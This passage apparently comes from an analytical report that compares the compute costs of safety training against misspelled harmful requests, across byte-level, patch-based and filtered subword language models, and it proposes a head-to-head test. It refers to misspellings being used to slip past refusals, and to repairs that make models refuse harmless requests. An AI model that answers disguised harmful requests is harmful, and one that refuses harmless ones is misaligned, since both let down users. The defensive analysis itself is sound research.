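Zhang and colleagues estimate that their training run took about 10^21 operations. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that much computation would train the original Qwen on about 6 billion tokens. At 500 tokens per safety example, that is about 12 million examples, more than 1,000 times as many as CoCoNot contributed to the Olmo 3 recipe. Computation is therefore unlikely to limit safety training on misspelled requests. It is harder to find training that works without making the model refuse harmless requests, as Li and colleagues' attempts at repair showed.

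Running costs matter more for a popular service, because the provider pays them with every message. A flat byte model needs about four times the computation for the same text, while the small byte-level filter described earlier would add less than 3% to the computation needed to read a prompt. A provider could run that filter, correct the spelling with a second model, and check every reply with a large classifier for less than the flat byte model would cost. It is unknown whether this combination would stop more harmful answers than the flat byte model, since the corrector and classifier also make mistakes.

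The choice is closer for patch-based models. A model like Bolmo takes about 20 to 25% longer to process the same text than the subword model it was converted from, and a patch-based model trained from scratch might need no more compute than a subword model. In that case, the main burden is the work of developing and serving an unfamiliar design. A developer who already wanted a byte-level model, for code or for languages that tokenizers handle badly, would get any improvement in refusals with almost no extra compute or work.

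A direct test could give two teams the same subword chat model and equal budgets. One team would convert the model to bytes and repeat its safety training. The other would keep the tokenizer and spend the money on altered safety examples and a filter. The test would then run both systems on the same misspelled requests, some harmful and some harmless, and report each system's refusal rates and running cost.
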